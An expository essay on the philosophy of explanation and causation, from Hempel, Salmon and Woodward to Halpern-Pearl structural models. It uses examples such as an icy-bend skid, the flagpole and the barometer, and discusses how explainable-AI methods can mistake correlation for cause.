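# What an explanation needs beyond correlation in knowledge-based and machine-learning systems

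## The parts of an explanation

An explanation is an answer to why something is so. A correlation is a statistical association between two things, whatever its source. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what an explanation requires, and the builders of computer programs faced the same question once their programs began to give advice on matters such as medical treatment. A doctor who gets such advice will want to know the reason for it, but the program may display only a correlation.

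The standard Latin terms are explanandum, for the fact or event that needs explaining, and explanans, for the facts offered to explain it. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, treat these as the two main elements of any explanation. These two elements are not enough to tell an explanation from a correlation, because any two correlated things can fill both roles. Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta (2015), in *An Ontology Design Pattern to Define Explanations*, add two more parts, context and theory. The context is the circumstances under which the explanans bears on the explanandum. The theory is the general law, principle or set of assumptions that justifies the step from explanans to explanandum, and it can be anything from a law of physics to common sense.

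### A skid on an icy bend

A car skids on a bend. When asked why, the driver says there was ice and she braked. The skid is the explanandum, and the ice and the braking are the explanans. Her speed, her tyres and the temperature belong to the context. The theory is friction, which she leaves out because every driver has some grasp of it.

The theory starts with the friction coefficient, μ, which is the ratio of the friction force to the force pressing two surfaces together. Persson and Xu (2025), in *Rubber Friction*, distinguish a static coefficient, which determines the force needed to start a slide, from a kinetic one for steady sliding. On a level road the pressing force is the car's weight, mg, so the tyres can supply a force of at most μmg. Changing the car's velocity at a rate a takes a force of ma. The mass cancels, so the car holds the road as long as a is no greater than μg. In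 presentation slides, the Finnish road-measurement firm Teconer (2022) puts μ at about 0.80 on a dry road and at 0.20 or less on hard ice. With g at 9.81 m/s², the tyres can change the car's velocity at up to about 7.8 m/s² on the dry road and at most about 2.0 m/s² on the ice.

Suppose the bend has a radius of 75 metres and the driver takes it at 40 km/h, which requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 1.6 m/s². She also brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s². The two accelerations are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem they combine to 2.2 m/s², slightly more than the ice allows. The table crudely treats the car as a single block, and it changes one factor at a time.

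| Situation | Needed (m/s²) | Available (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, braking, 40 km/h | 2.2 | 2.0 | skid |
| Dry road, braking, 40 km/h | 2.2 | 7.8 | no skid |
| Ice, no braking, 40 km/h | 1.6 | 2.0 | no skid |
| Ice, braking, 20 km/h | 1.6 | 2.0 | no skid |

Tyres matter in the same way. VTI (2023), the Swedish road research institute, ran brake tests on 14 all-season tyres on packed snow, ice and asphalt, and found that their grip differed greatly. On tyres that reach a grip of only 0.10 on the ice, this car would slide even without braking.

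Without the explanandum, "there was ice and she braked" is a pair of facts that answers no question. The same facts might explain why she was late or why she swore. Without the explanans, we still have the physics and the speed, but they fit a patch of oil just as well as a patch of ice.

Missing context is easier to overlook. Other drivers braked on the same ice that morning and stayed on the road. Ice and braking alone do not explain why her car didn't, and someone told only that much could reasonably doubt the explanation.

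Without a theory, an explanation of a car accident is only a list of things that were true at the time: the road was icy, the driver braked, the radio was on, and it was a Tuesday. A theory of friction gives a reason to keep the ice and the braking and drop the rest. It also lets us work out what would have happened in cases that didn't occur, such as taking the same bend at 20 km/h.

The line between explanans and context is not sharp. In the table, speed makes as much difference as braking, and an insurer might well put speed first. Which facts go into the explanans depends partly on what the questioner takes for granted. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) also counts the person who receives the explanation as part of the context. That person differs from the circumstances of the skid, because what the questioner knows does not affect the tyres' grip.

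A theory also doesn't have to explain every fact it relies on. The driver's explanation relies on a low value of μ, which becomes a new explanandum if we ask why ice is slippery. Physicists have not agreed on an answer, as *Why ice is so slippery* (Bore, Persson and Sveinsson, 2026) reports. That paper argues for heat generated by the sliding itself. When its simulations of ice against glass left out that heat, friction was far too high and rose with speed, whereas in experiments it falls. With the heat included, the predictions matched the measurements well. *Cold self-lubrication of sliding ice* (Atila, Sukhomlinov and Müser, 2024), which also used simulations, concludes that ice surfaces liquefy mostly because sliding disorders them mechanically, without melting in the thermodynamic sense. Neither result applies directly to the bend, because tyres are made of neither glass nor ice. The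 driver doesn't need to resolve the dispute, because her explanation only requires μ to be low, and a measurement is enough to establish that.

### Correlations that do not explain

Suppose the local council records every skid and compares these records with its other figures. Some of those figures will correlate with the skids without explaining them.

One possibility is coincidence. If we compare the daily count of skids with a few thousand other series, such as cinema ticket sales, lost umbrellas and winning lottery numbers, a few of them will rise and fall with it all winter by luck. These matches will probably be gone a year later.

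A common cause is harder to spot because the correlation it produces lasts. Frost bursts pipes and makes cars skid, so the two happen on the same days every winter. A plumber's call log would predict skids fairly well, but cars would skid just as often if every household in town insulated its pipes.

Causation can also run the other way. The roads with the most "slippery road" signs may well have the most skids, because the council puts up signs where cars have skidded. Someone who thought the signs caused the skids would remove the signs to prevent skidding.

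Ice and skids correlate too, and in that case the ice really is a cause, but the data alone don't distinguish this correlation from the one between burst pipes and skids. The usual way to tell them apart is to intervene, which means changing one variable from outside so that any change in another can count as its effect. Salting the bend reduces skids, but insulating the pipes does not. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) allow that an explanation may point to a mere association. They observe, however, that people usually want a causal link, in which the explanans makes a difference to the explanandum, and that causal links are harder to establish.

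### Written rules and fitted regularities

Computer programs acquire their regularities in two ways. A knowledge-based system draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down. Expert systems, which hold the rules of a specialist such as a physician, are the classic kind. A knowledge-based system for road safety might contain the rule "if the temperature is below zero and the road is wet, warn of ice". When it issues a warning, it can display the rule that produced it. The person who wrote the rule presumably had a reason for it, but the program may not include that reason.

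A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from a fit to data. Neural networks are the best-known example, but a much smaller one shows the principle. Let the program compute a risk score for each stretch of road:

score = w₁ × frost + w₂ × speed + w₃ × number of warning signs

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ start at arbitrary values. The training procedure compares the scores with the recorded skids, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. If the number of signs helps to predict skids, w₃ will end up positive, and no step in the procedure takes into account that the skids came first. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes models of this kind as classifying or predicting "by relying on statistical association".

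Where a regularity comes from does not determine whether it explains anything. An expert can write a rule that records only a correlation, and a fitted weight can correspond to a true cause. But the person who wrote a rule may be able to supply the missing theory, whereas nobody chose the value of a fitted weight, so there is no such person to ask. Chari et al. (2020) describe a corresponding shift in what gets explained. The later expert systems typically addressed what, why and how questions, while work on machine learning has concentrated on identifying the inputs most associated with each output.

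### Why patients die, and why the program printed "low risk"

Suppose a hospital's trained model prints "low risk" beside a patient's name. Two different facts could properly be the explanandum, or the thing to be explained. One is a fact about the world, that some patients with this illness die and others survive, and explaining it involves infection, organs and treatment. The other is a fact about the program, that it printed "low risk", and explaining it involves inputs and arithmetic. In this case, the patient's age and blood pressure put the score below a threshold.

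The two are easy to confuse. Freiesleben and König write Y for the outcome in the world and Ŷ for the model's prediction of it. They attribute much of the confusion in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for making the behaviour of such models intelligible, to uncertainty about which of the two is the explanandum. Most of the field's own definitions are about the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of the reasoning, functioning or behaviour of a machine-learning model, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) gives the usual explanandum as a model or its decision. That choice is legitimate, but the resulting explanation can be mistaken for an account of patients. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists presenting a model's correlations as explanations of the world among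 the field's characteristic errors.

Most of the displays in question are post-hoc explanations, that is, accounts of a trained model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods work from outside, as *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes: they alter the inputs and record how the output moves, or assign each input a share of the credit. (Leue and colleagues use "post-hoc" differently, for any explanation that comes after the event it explains.)

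Each of the two explananda has its own measure of quality. Reliability is how well a model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes.

A model can be reliable, and its explanation faithful, without either revealing the cause of the illness. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss a 2021 experiment in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on images held back from training. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, picked out areas of the lung but also the laterality markers, the small labels that show left and right. The researchers then intervened by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative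 image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size.

So the markers were a cause of the program's output, and the maps showed them faithfully, but the markers did not cause infection. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the source was correlated with both the look of the image and the diagnosis, much as frost is correlated with both burst pipes and skids. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals, where that link no longer held.

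New data exposed the fault in that experiment, but Oh and Jin argue that this need not always happen. If a misleading feature matches the diagnosis in every testable group of patients, a model built on that feature and a model built on the disease will make the same predictions, and no test of reliability on those patients can tell them apart. Testing faithfulness doesn't help either, because faithfulness depends only on the model. Oh and Jin concede that reliability may be enough for prediction. A claim about how the illness works requires evidence or theory from elsewhere.

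One reply is to build known causes into the model before training, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may then describe the world correctly, as far as the built-in structure goes. But the designer, rather than the data, supplied that theory. An explanation can therefore look complete even though its most important part came from someone other than its apparent source. This is why, in any case, whether it involves a driver, an expert system or a neural network, we need to ask which of the four components are present and who supplied them.

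## The flagpole, the barometer and the contraceptive pill

The calculation for the icy bend used facts about one car and the laws of friction and motion to derive that the car would skid. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, took this kind of derivation to be the basic pattern of explanation in science. Philosophers have argued with them ever since, and three of the best-known objections use the examples of a flagpole, a barometer and a man who takes contraceptive pills. Each example fits the pattern, or very nearly, without explaining anything.

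### Explanation as derivation

Hempel and Oppenheim's own first example is a thermometer. If you plunge a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury, which sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This account contains particular facts (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot) and general laws (how far glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together they entail that the column will drop and then rise. The general form is:

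```
C1, C2, ..., Ck    particular conditions
L1, L2, ..., Lr    general laws
-------------------------------------------
E                  description of the event
```

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, or D-N model, after deduction and the Greek word for law. Hempel and Oppenheim count the laws as part of the explanans. If an explanation is divided into four components instead of two, the laws are the theory, and the particular conditions cover both the explanans and the context.

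A sound explanation has to meet four conditions of adequacy:

- The explanandum follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include at least one general law, and the derivation fails without it.
- Experiment or observation could test the premises, at least in principle.
- The premises are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring an explanation to be strongly supported by evidence instead of true. They decided against it because an account could then be a correct explanation for fifty years and stop being one when new evidence turned up. They preferred to say that such an account had never been a correct explanation.

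The condition about laws excludes some trivial arguments. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel discusses soap bubbles that swell and then shrink under the rim of a glass. TheProposition "the bubbles swelled and then shrank" implies that they swelled, but doesn't explain why. The condition also excludes accidental generalisations. Suppose that every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald. That can't explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald. A law supports claims about cases that never occurred, such as what a gas would have done if heated, whereas the fact about the board gives no reason to think that a new member would be bald. Hempel admitted that this doesn't define a law, and that he had no satisfactory definition.

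Hempel and Oppenheim argue that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. We explain an event when we know it has happened and then find premises from which it follows, and we predict it when we derive it from those premises beforehand. They regard "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" as incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. In Hempel's later wording, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected.

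Many regularities hold only most of the time, and Hempel added the inductive-statistical (I-S) model to cover these. Suppose that 90% of patients with a streptococcal infection recover if they take penicillin, and that John Jones took it and recovered. The premises don't entail his recovery, but they make it very probable, and Hempel counts that as an explanation. If the figure had been 30%, his taking penicillin would not have explained his recovery.

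Unlike deductive arguments, two statistical arguments can both have true premises and still support opposite conclusions. Some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin, and if Jones has one of these, his recovery becomes improbable. Hempel's remedy, the "requirement of maximal specificity", was roughly that the argument must include everything known that would change the probability.

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a similar, independent movement from deduction to statistics in artificial intelligence. But in both of Hempel's models, an explanation is an argument, as Salmon observes in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. The three counterexamples are good arguments that fail as explanations.

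### Three good arguments that explain nothing

A flagpole 20 metres high stands on level ground, and the sun is 53.1 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top form a right-angled triangle. The length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ = 20 / 1.33 ≈ 15 metres.

This is a perfectly good D-N explanation of the shadow. But we can rearrange the formula and start from the shadow:

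h = s × tan θ = 15 × 1.33 ≈ 20 metres.

The premises are still true and testable, and the derivation still needs the law. It also gives us the height of the pole without a ladder. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 20 metres high. To explain that, we would need to know why whoever ordered the pole chose that height. We can also derive the position of the sun from the pole and its shadow, but they don't explain why the sun is there.

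Hempel knew about this objection but was not persuaded by it. Woodward (2022) reports in *Flagpoles anyone?* that Hempel regarded the direction of explanation as "pragmatic", a matter of what people happen to find illuminating. On that view, nothing is objectively wrong with the derivation that starts from the shadow.

The barometer raises a different difficulty. When its reading drops sharply, a storm often follows. If this always happened, a sharp drop today and the regularity would together entail a storm. The drop would then be an excellent predictor of the storm, but it wouldn't explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. Burst pipes likewise predict skids without explaining them.

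A defender of the D-N model can reply that barometers stick and break, so the regularity isn't a law. This reply is less convincing for the I-S model, which appears to require only a regularity that holds most of the time. Hempel distinguished asking for an explanation of something from asking for reasons to believe it, and he argued that an adequate answer to the first also answers the second. The converse fails here, because the reading is a very good reason to believe that a storm is coming but doesn't explain the storm.

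Salmon's example again involves John Jones, who now takes his wife's contraceptive pills. All men who regularly take contraceptive pills fail to become pregnant, and Jones regularly takes them, so he fails to become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that denying that the generalisation about men is a law would need a principled basis, and the generalisation arguably meets Hempel's criteria. It even supports claims about cases that never occurred, such as that Jones's brother wouldn't become pregnant if he took the pills. In a similar example from Henry Kyburg, a witch touches some table salt with her wand and the salt then dissolves in water, as all salt touched this way does.

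An idle premise does no harm to an argument, as Salmon remarked, but it ruins an explanation. He concluded that explanations are not arguments.

### What statistics can add

In Salmon's statistical-relevance model, or S-R model, of 1971, an explanation is a collection of facts that make a difference to the probability of the outcome. Take a population A, an outcome B and a property C. C is statistically relevant to B within A exactly when

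P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

The left-hand side is the probability of B among members of A who also have C, and the right-hand side is its probability among all members of A.

To explain why a member of population A has property B, we first state the probability of B in the whole population. Then we divide the population into groups with different probabilities of B until no further property would change the probability within any group. Finally, we state which group the individual belongs to. Suppose that 90% of patients who have an ordinary streptococcal strain and take penicillin recover quickly, that 10% of all other patients do, and that the two groups are equal in size. The overall figure is then 50%. An S-R explanation of one patient's quick recovery consists of these three percentages and the group she belongs to.

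The probability doesn't have to be high. If an untreated patient with a resistant strain recovers quickly, the explanation includes the 10% probability of her doing so, which is lower than the overall figure. Salmon's condition is only that the two probabilities differ, although Valentino and Freitas summarise the model as one in which the explanans increases the probability of the explanandum. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same facts would explain either outcome, whether or not the patient recovers quickly. He argued that when an outcome is truly a matter of chance, no further fact separates the two cases, so we understand the unlikely result as well as the likely one. This argument suits radioactive decay better than infections, where there probably are further facts that nobody has measured.

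The S-R model disposes of the pills easily. In a population of both sexes, people who take them become pregnant at a different rate from people who don't, so the pills look relevant at first. Once we divide the population by sex, the difference among men disappears:

P(pregnant | man who takes the pills) = P(pregnant | man) = 0.

Taking contraceptive pills lowers the chance of pregnancy among women but makes no difference among men. Jones is a man, so the pills don't explain why he did not become pregnant. Likewise, the witch's wand doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, because salt dissolves in water with or without a spell.

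The barometer takes a little more work, because its reading really is relevant to storms. Here are some invented records for 1,000 days, on which the instrument occasionally fails:

| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm | Share with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Drops | 190 | 133 | 70% |
| Falling | Doesn't drop | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Not falling | Drops | 40 | 4 | 10% |
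| Not falling | Doesn't drop | 760 | 76 | 10% |

A storm occurs on 220 of the 1,000 days, or 22%. On the 230 days when the reading drops, there are 137 storms, or 60%. By Salmon's condition, then, the reading is relevant. But if the pressure is falling, the chance of a storm is 70% whatever the barometer does, and if it isn't falling, the chance is 10% whatever the barometer does. In symbols,

P(storm | pressure falls and reading drops) = P(storm | pressure falls).

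Philosophers say that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm. The reading does not screen off the pressure, because among days when the reading drops, a storm is seven times as common if the pressure is really falling. The explanation therefore includes the pressure and leaves out the reading.

The flagpole remains, and here statistical relevance is no help, because it is symmetrical. Leaving the population A unstated, the definition of conditional probability gives

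P(B | C) / P(B) = P(C | B) / P(C).

In the table, a storm is about 2.7 times as likely given a dropping reading as it is on an average day, and a dropping reading is about 2.7 times as likely given a storm. In a collection of flagpoles, shadow length would be relevant to pole height for the same reason that pole height is relevant to shadow length.

A third variable doesn't always settle the direction of causation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if B causes both A and C, the pattern of relevance and screening off is the same as if A caused B and B caused C. A machine whose needle controlled the air pressure, which in turn controlled the weather, could therefore produce the same 1,000 days of records as an ordinary barometer. The records couldn't distinguish the two devices, even though pressing the machine's needle would bring storms and pressing the barometer's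 does nothing to the weather.

Salmon later gave up trying to define causal relationships in purely statistical terms and turned to the physical processes that connect causes with effects.

### Woodward's interventions

James Woodward bases his account of explanation on what happens under an intervention, such as pressing a barometer's needle. Woodward (2000) proposed that explanatory relationships are those that could, in principle, be used for manipulation and control. They show how the explanandum would change if something else changed. His later paper on flagpoles uses a simple definition of cause, under which X causes Y exactly when an intervention on X is possible and at least one such intervention would change Y.

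Everything now depends on what counts as an intervention. Changing X from outside is not enough. If the intervention affects Y at all, it must do so only through the change in X. Nor may anything else that influences Y confound it. Several ordinary ways of changing things fail this test:

- Sawing the top off a flagpole shortens the shadow, but this is no test of whether shadows affect poles. The saw acts on the pole directly.
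- A fall in air pressure lowers the barometer reading, but it also reaches the weather by another route.
- A man who presses the needle only when he sees black clouds will find that storms often follow. His timing depends on something that is itself connected with storms.

Woodward distinguishes hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention takes complete control of X and disconnects it from its usual causes, as when somebody glues the needle in place. A soft intervention adds an independent source of variation and leaves the usual causes at work. An example is hanging a small weight on the needle on randomly chosen days, because the needle would still respond to the pressure.

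The definition concerns what would happen if someone carried out the intervention, so nobody has to carry it out. On Woodward's view, researchers who draw causal conclusions from observations alone are trying to predict the results of experiments they haven't performed.

On this account, an explanation answers "what if things had been different?" questions. The table for the icy bend answered three of them, including what would have happened on a dry road. Tiddi and colleagues surveyed ideas of explanation in several disciplines and found the same conception in neuroscience. They also found the view there that an explanation needs no law as long as the relationship is stable under some range of interventions.

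Woodward calls this stability invariance. A relationship is invariant if it still holds when the values of its variables change. Newton's law of gravitation still gives the correct force after we change either mass or the distance between them. The statement about the school board is not invariant. If the town appointed a man with a full head of hair, he would keep his hair and the generalisation would become false.

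Invariance comes in degrees, so Woodward's account can handle generalisations that are neither laws nor accidents. Mendel's law of segregation, for example, gives each of an organism's two variants of a gene a 50% chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell, but some variants are passed on more than half the time. A rule with such exceptions is awkward for the D-N model, which requires a law. Woodward's account allows the rule to explain inheritance wherever it holds.

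Interventionism also makes everyday explanations easier to understand. Michael Scriven objected to Hempel that "my knee hit the desk, and that tipped over the inkwell" explains the stain without mentioning any law. Hempel answered that the word "cause" tacitly refers to one. An interventionist can say that Scriven's sentence explains the stain because we learn from it what would have happened if the knee had missed.

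### The three examples again

If we cut 8 metres off the top of the flagpole, the formula gives a shadow of 9 metres, and that is what we would find. If we instead leave the pole alone and replace the sun with a distant lamp at 45 degrees, the shadow becomes 20 metres long. The pole's height and the angle of the light both make a difference to the shadow.

To intervene on the shadow, Woodward suggests a barrier that keeps the sunlight off the pole. The shadow vanishes, but the pole is still 20 metres high. The rearranged formula, h = s × tan θ, would give a height of zero. It is algebraically equivalent to the original formula, but it fails as a claim about what the height depends on, because interfering with the shadow does not change the height.

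This answers Hempel without appealing to what people find illuminating. We can use either derivation to draw conclusions about a pole we haven't touched, but only the one that starts from the height and the angle lets us predict what would happen if we changed something.

For the barometer we can put a number on the difference between observing and intervening. Suppose that someone presses the needle down on randomly chosen days. The pressure falls on 20% of those days, as it does on 20% of all days, because the needle has no influence on it. With "do" for an intervention, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the two probabilities are:

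P(storm | reading drops) = 137 / 230 ≈ 60%

P(storm | do(reading drops)) = 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%.

The second figure is the overall frequency of storms, so pressing the needle doesn't change the chance of a storm. With the imaginary machine, the figure would be 60%, because pressing the needle would lower the pressure. The barometer and the machine have identical records, but this experiment distinguishes them.

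If John Jones stopped taking his contraceptive pills, he still wouldn't become pregnant. If a woman who relies on the pills stopped taking them, her chance of pregnancy would go up. The regularity that men who take the pills don't become pregnant has no exceptions, which makes it more dependable than Mendel's law, but all we can learn from it about changing whether they take the pills is that nothing would happen. Jones doesn't become pregnant because of his anatomy.

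### Circularity and the direction of causes

The definition of a cause relies on interventions, and an intervention is itself a kind of cause because it has to make X change. The definition therefore looks circular.

The circularity is less damaging than it sounds, because the definition can guide an experiment without assuming its result. To find out whether the needle affects storms, we need to know that a finger moves the needle and has no other influence on storms. We don't need to know beforehand whether the needle affects them. The definition can't define causation for someone who lacks the concept, and Woodward doesn't claim that it can. He also concedes that someone puzzled about why causes have a direction at all will find the appeal to interventions less than satisfying.

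Timing is often good evidence of which thing is the cause, as Woodward agrees, but defining the cause as whatever comes first has two problems. The definition does fit the flagpole, because light takes about 83 nanoseconds to travel the 25 metres from the top of the 20-metre pole to the tip of its shadow, so the shadow arrives slightly late. But some variables, such as a country's economic output per quarter, are too coarse to put in order, and researchers still judge which way the influence runs. Time order also doesn't answer Hempel, who knew that some derivations start from later facts and end with earlier ones, and wanted to know why that should make them worse explanations.

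Woodward looks instead for features of the world that go with causal direction and that we can observe without an experiment. One is statistical independence. A pole's height doesn't vary with the angle of the sun, but the length of its shadow does, which suggests that height and angle are separate inputs and the shadow is the result. The sun's daily movement is in effect a soft intervention on the shadow, and the pole's height doesn't change in response.

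Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, argue that any such connection is contingent at best, and they doubt that the direction of causation rests on it. For example, suppose that towns nearer the equator, where the noon sun is higher, happen to buy taller flagpoles. Pole height and sun angle would then be correlated, but shadows would still have no effect on poles. Woodward allows for such exceptions. He says that nothing guarantees independence, that where it is absent we have to understand the direction in some other way, and that he is not offering a theory of what causal direction consists in. Elliott and Lange want such a theory, and independence does not look like a promising basis for one. The barrier test is unaffected, since it also works in the towns near the equator.

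A different objection concerns the choice of variables. We can use interventions to find out which variables make a difference once somebody has chosen them, but Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism does too little to constrain the choice. A storm depends on the air pressure and also on the positions and speeds of a vast number of molecules. Most people would say the explanation that cites pressure is better. Some philosophers had hoped that interventionism would show why, and would justify the relatively abstract explanations of biology, psychology and economics in the same way, but Franklin-Hall concludes that it can't do so as it stands.

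### Strawberries and bridges

Some explanations don't seem to involve causes. A mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3. In eighteenth-century Königsberg, nobody managed a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. The bridges joined four areas of land, and each area had an odd number of bridges. Any area where such a walk neither starts nor ends needs an even number, because each arrival requires a departure, so at most two areas can have an odd number.

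Both explanations let us answer "what if?" questions. With 24 strawberries, each child would have got eight. If any one of the seven bridges had been missing, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. Somebody could eat a strawberry or demolish a bridge, so part of the interventionist account still applies. But no one can intervene on the fact that 3 doesn't divide 23, or on the theorem about odd and even numbers of bridges. The step from the layout of the bridges to the impossibility of the walk also isn't a causal process.

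Woodward replies mostly by limiting the scope of his account to causal explanation and considering separately how far it extends to non-causal explanation. Ross and Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that the strawberry and bridge examples may not belong together and may need different analyses.

Dropping interventions and keeping only the "what if?" questions would bring back the original problem, that the shadow's length seems to explain the pole's height, although the account would be simpler and would cover both mathematics and flagpoles. With the sun at 53.1 degrees, there is a natural sense in which, if the shadow had been 9 metres long, the pole would have been 12 metres high.

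## Why Mr Johansson fell ill, and what the hearer already knows

Interventions can show which facts made a difference to an event, but there are usually many such facts, and the person asking for an explanation already knows some of them. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors centred his account of explanation on what that person already knows. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) uses his example of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer and worked for years in asbestos manufacturing.

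Suppose somebody asks why Mr Johansson is ill. If she knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but has never heard about his job with asbestos, she lacks the explanans, and telling her about the job answers her question. If she knows about the job but not the danger, she lacks the theory and needs to be told how asbestos fibres are linked to cancer.

### Three equations for Mr Johansson

Halpern and Pearl describe the world with structural equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and it represents a separate mechanism that we can alter without altering the rest. A small model of Johansson's case might be:

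```
J = U1
S = U2
C = max(J, S)
```

J is 1 if he worked with asbestos and 0 if he didn't. S is 1 if he smoked heavily, and C is 1 if he has lung cancer, which in this model happens if J or S is 1. U1 and U2 stand for whatever led him to take the job and to smoke, respectively, and the model takes their values as given. The third equation oversimplifies the medicine, since many people who smoke or work with asbestos never get lung cancer.

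To find out what would have happened if Johansson had never taken the job, we replace the first equation with J = 0 and leave the others unchanged. If he didn't smoke, C becomes 0. If we instead replace the third equation with C = 0, as if a drug had prevented the cancer, J keeps its value. The equations therefore have a direction, unlike the flagpole formula, which we could rearrange freely.

### Four clauses and two hearers

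Halpern and Pearl represent what the hearer knows by the set of possibilities that she can't rule out. The first hearer knows the three equations and knows that Johansson is ill, so for her there are three possibilities: he worked with asbestos, he smoked, or he did both. Relative to such a set, a fact explains the illness if it satisfies four clauses:

1. The hearer knows the explanandum: Johansson is ill in every possibility.
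2. The explanans would be a cause: it causes the illness in every possibility in which it is true.
3. The explanans is minimal: no part of it would satisfy clause 2 alone.
4. The hearer doesn't already know the explanans: it is true in at least one possibility and false in at least one other.

The job satisfies clause 1, because Johansson is ill in all three possibilities. Clause 2 has to be checked in the two possibilities where he had the job. If he didn't smoke, he would have stayed healthy without the job, so the job is a cause. He would have fallen ill anyway if he did smoke, but Halpern and Pearl still count the job as a cause, because their definition lets us suppose, within limits, that other variables had different values, and the job would have made the difference if he hadn't smoked. Clause 3 holds because the job is a single fact, whereas "he worked with asbestos and liked herring"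 would fail. Clause 4 holds because the hearer can't rule out that he smoked and never went near asbestos.

"He smoked heavily" also counts as an explanation, even if Johansson never smoked, because the basic definition requires only that something would explain the illness if it were true. Halpern and Pearl note that we can easily add a requirement of truth, which would leave only his job as an explanation.

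The second hearer knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos but is unsure of the equations. For such hearers, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a pair of some causal information and a fact. Here the pair would be "asbestos causes lung cancer" and "he worked with asbestos". But clause 4, as printed, still requires that the hearer not know the fact. Taken literally, their general definition therefore rejects the kind of answer they recommend for her.

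Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, use a house fire to raise the same problem. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that it hadn't rained recently, but he doesn't know whether either can cause a fire. If he asks why the house caught fire, the best answer seems to be "it had a thatched roof", which he already knows. They mention the possible defence that the real explanans is the causal information this answer conveys.

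We can make that defence precise with a device from Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*. They turn doubt about the equations into doubt about a background variable that determines which equations hold. Let L be 1 if asbestos causes lung cancer and 0 if it doesn't, with its value set from the background in the same way as J and S:

C = max(J × L, S).

The second hearer knows that J is 1. She also knows that at least one of L and S is 1, because Johansson is ill. L is now in the same position as J was for the first hearer, and it satisfies the same four clauses.

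| What the hearer knows, besides the illness | "He worked with asbestos" | "Asbestos causes lung cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos causes lung cancer | explains | already known |
| He worked with asbestos | already known | explains |
| Both, and that he never smoked | already known | already known |

L is an odd variable because nobody could have made asbestos harmless, unlike Johansson's work in the factory, which somebody could have prevented. The calculation treats the theory as one more fact that a hearer may or may not know.

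Clause 2 is the main departure from Gärdenfors. For him, the explanans only has to make the illness more probable, given what the hearer believed before she learned of the illness. Halpern and Pearl object that this confuses correlation with causation and would let a falling barometer explain rain. Suppose Johansson subscribes to a trade magazine for asbestos workers. His subscription makes lung cancer more probable, but cancelling it wouldn't have saved him, so it fails clause 2. It may still sound like an explanation to someone who can infer his job from it.

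Real causes often satisfy clause 2 only some of the time. In another of Gärdenfors's examples, Victoria has a tan and has been to the Canary Islands, but it may have been cloudy there and she may have got the tan at a salon. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation. Its "goodness" is the probability that the holiday caused the tan, given that she went. If the hearer is 90% sure that it was sunny, the goodness is 0.9. Johansson's job would also be a partial explanation if the medicine in that example were more realistic.

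### Later versions of the definition

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the underlying definition of a cause by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. But Billy's rock didn't in fact hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. The definition therefore counts her throw as a cause, but not Billy's.

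This change affects the case where Johansson both smoked and worked with asbestos. We can no longer suppose that he didn't smoke, so neither factor alone is a cause, although the two together are. Under clause 2, his job would then not count as an explanation. The revised definition of explanation requires only that some part of the explanans be part of a cause, but it also requires that an intervention bringing about the explanans be enough to produce the illness in every possibility. Clause 4 becomes optional, so a fact the hearer already knows can be an explanation, though a trivial one.

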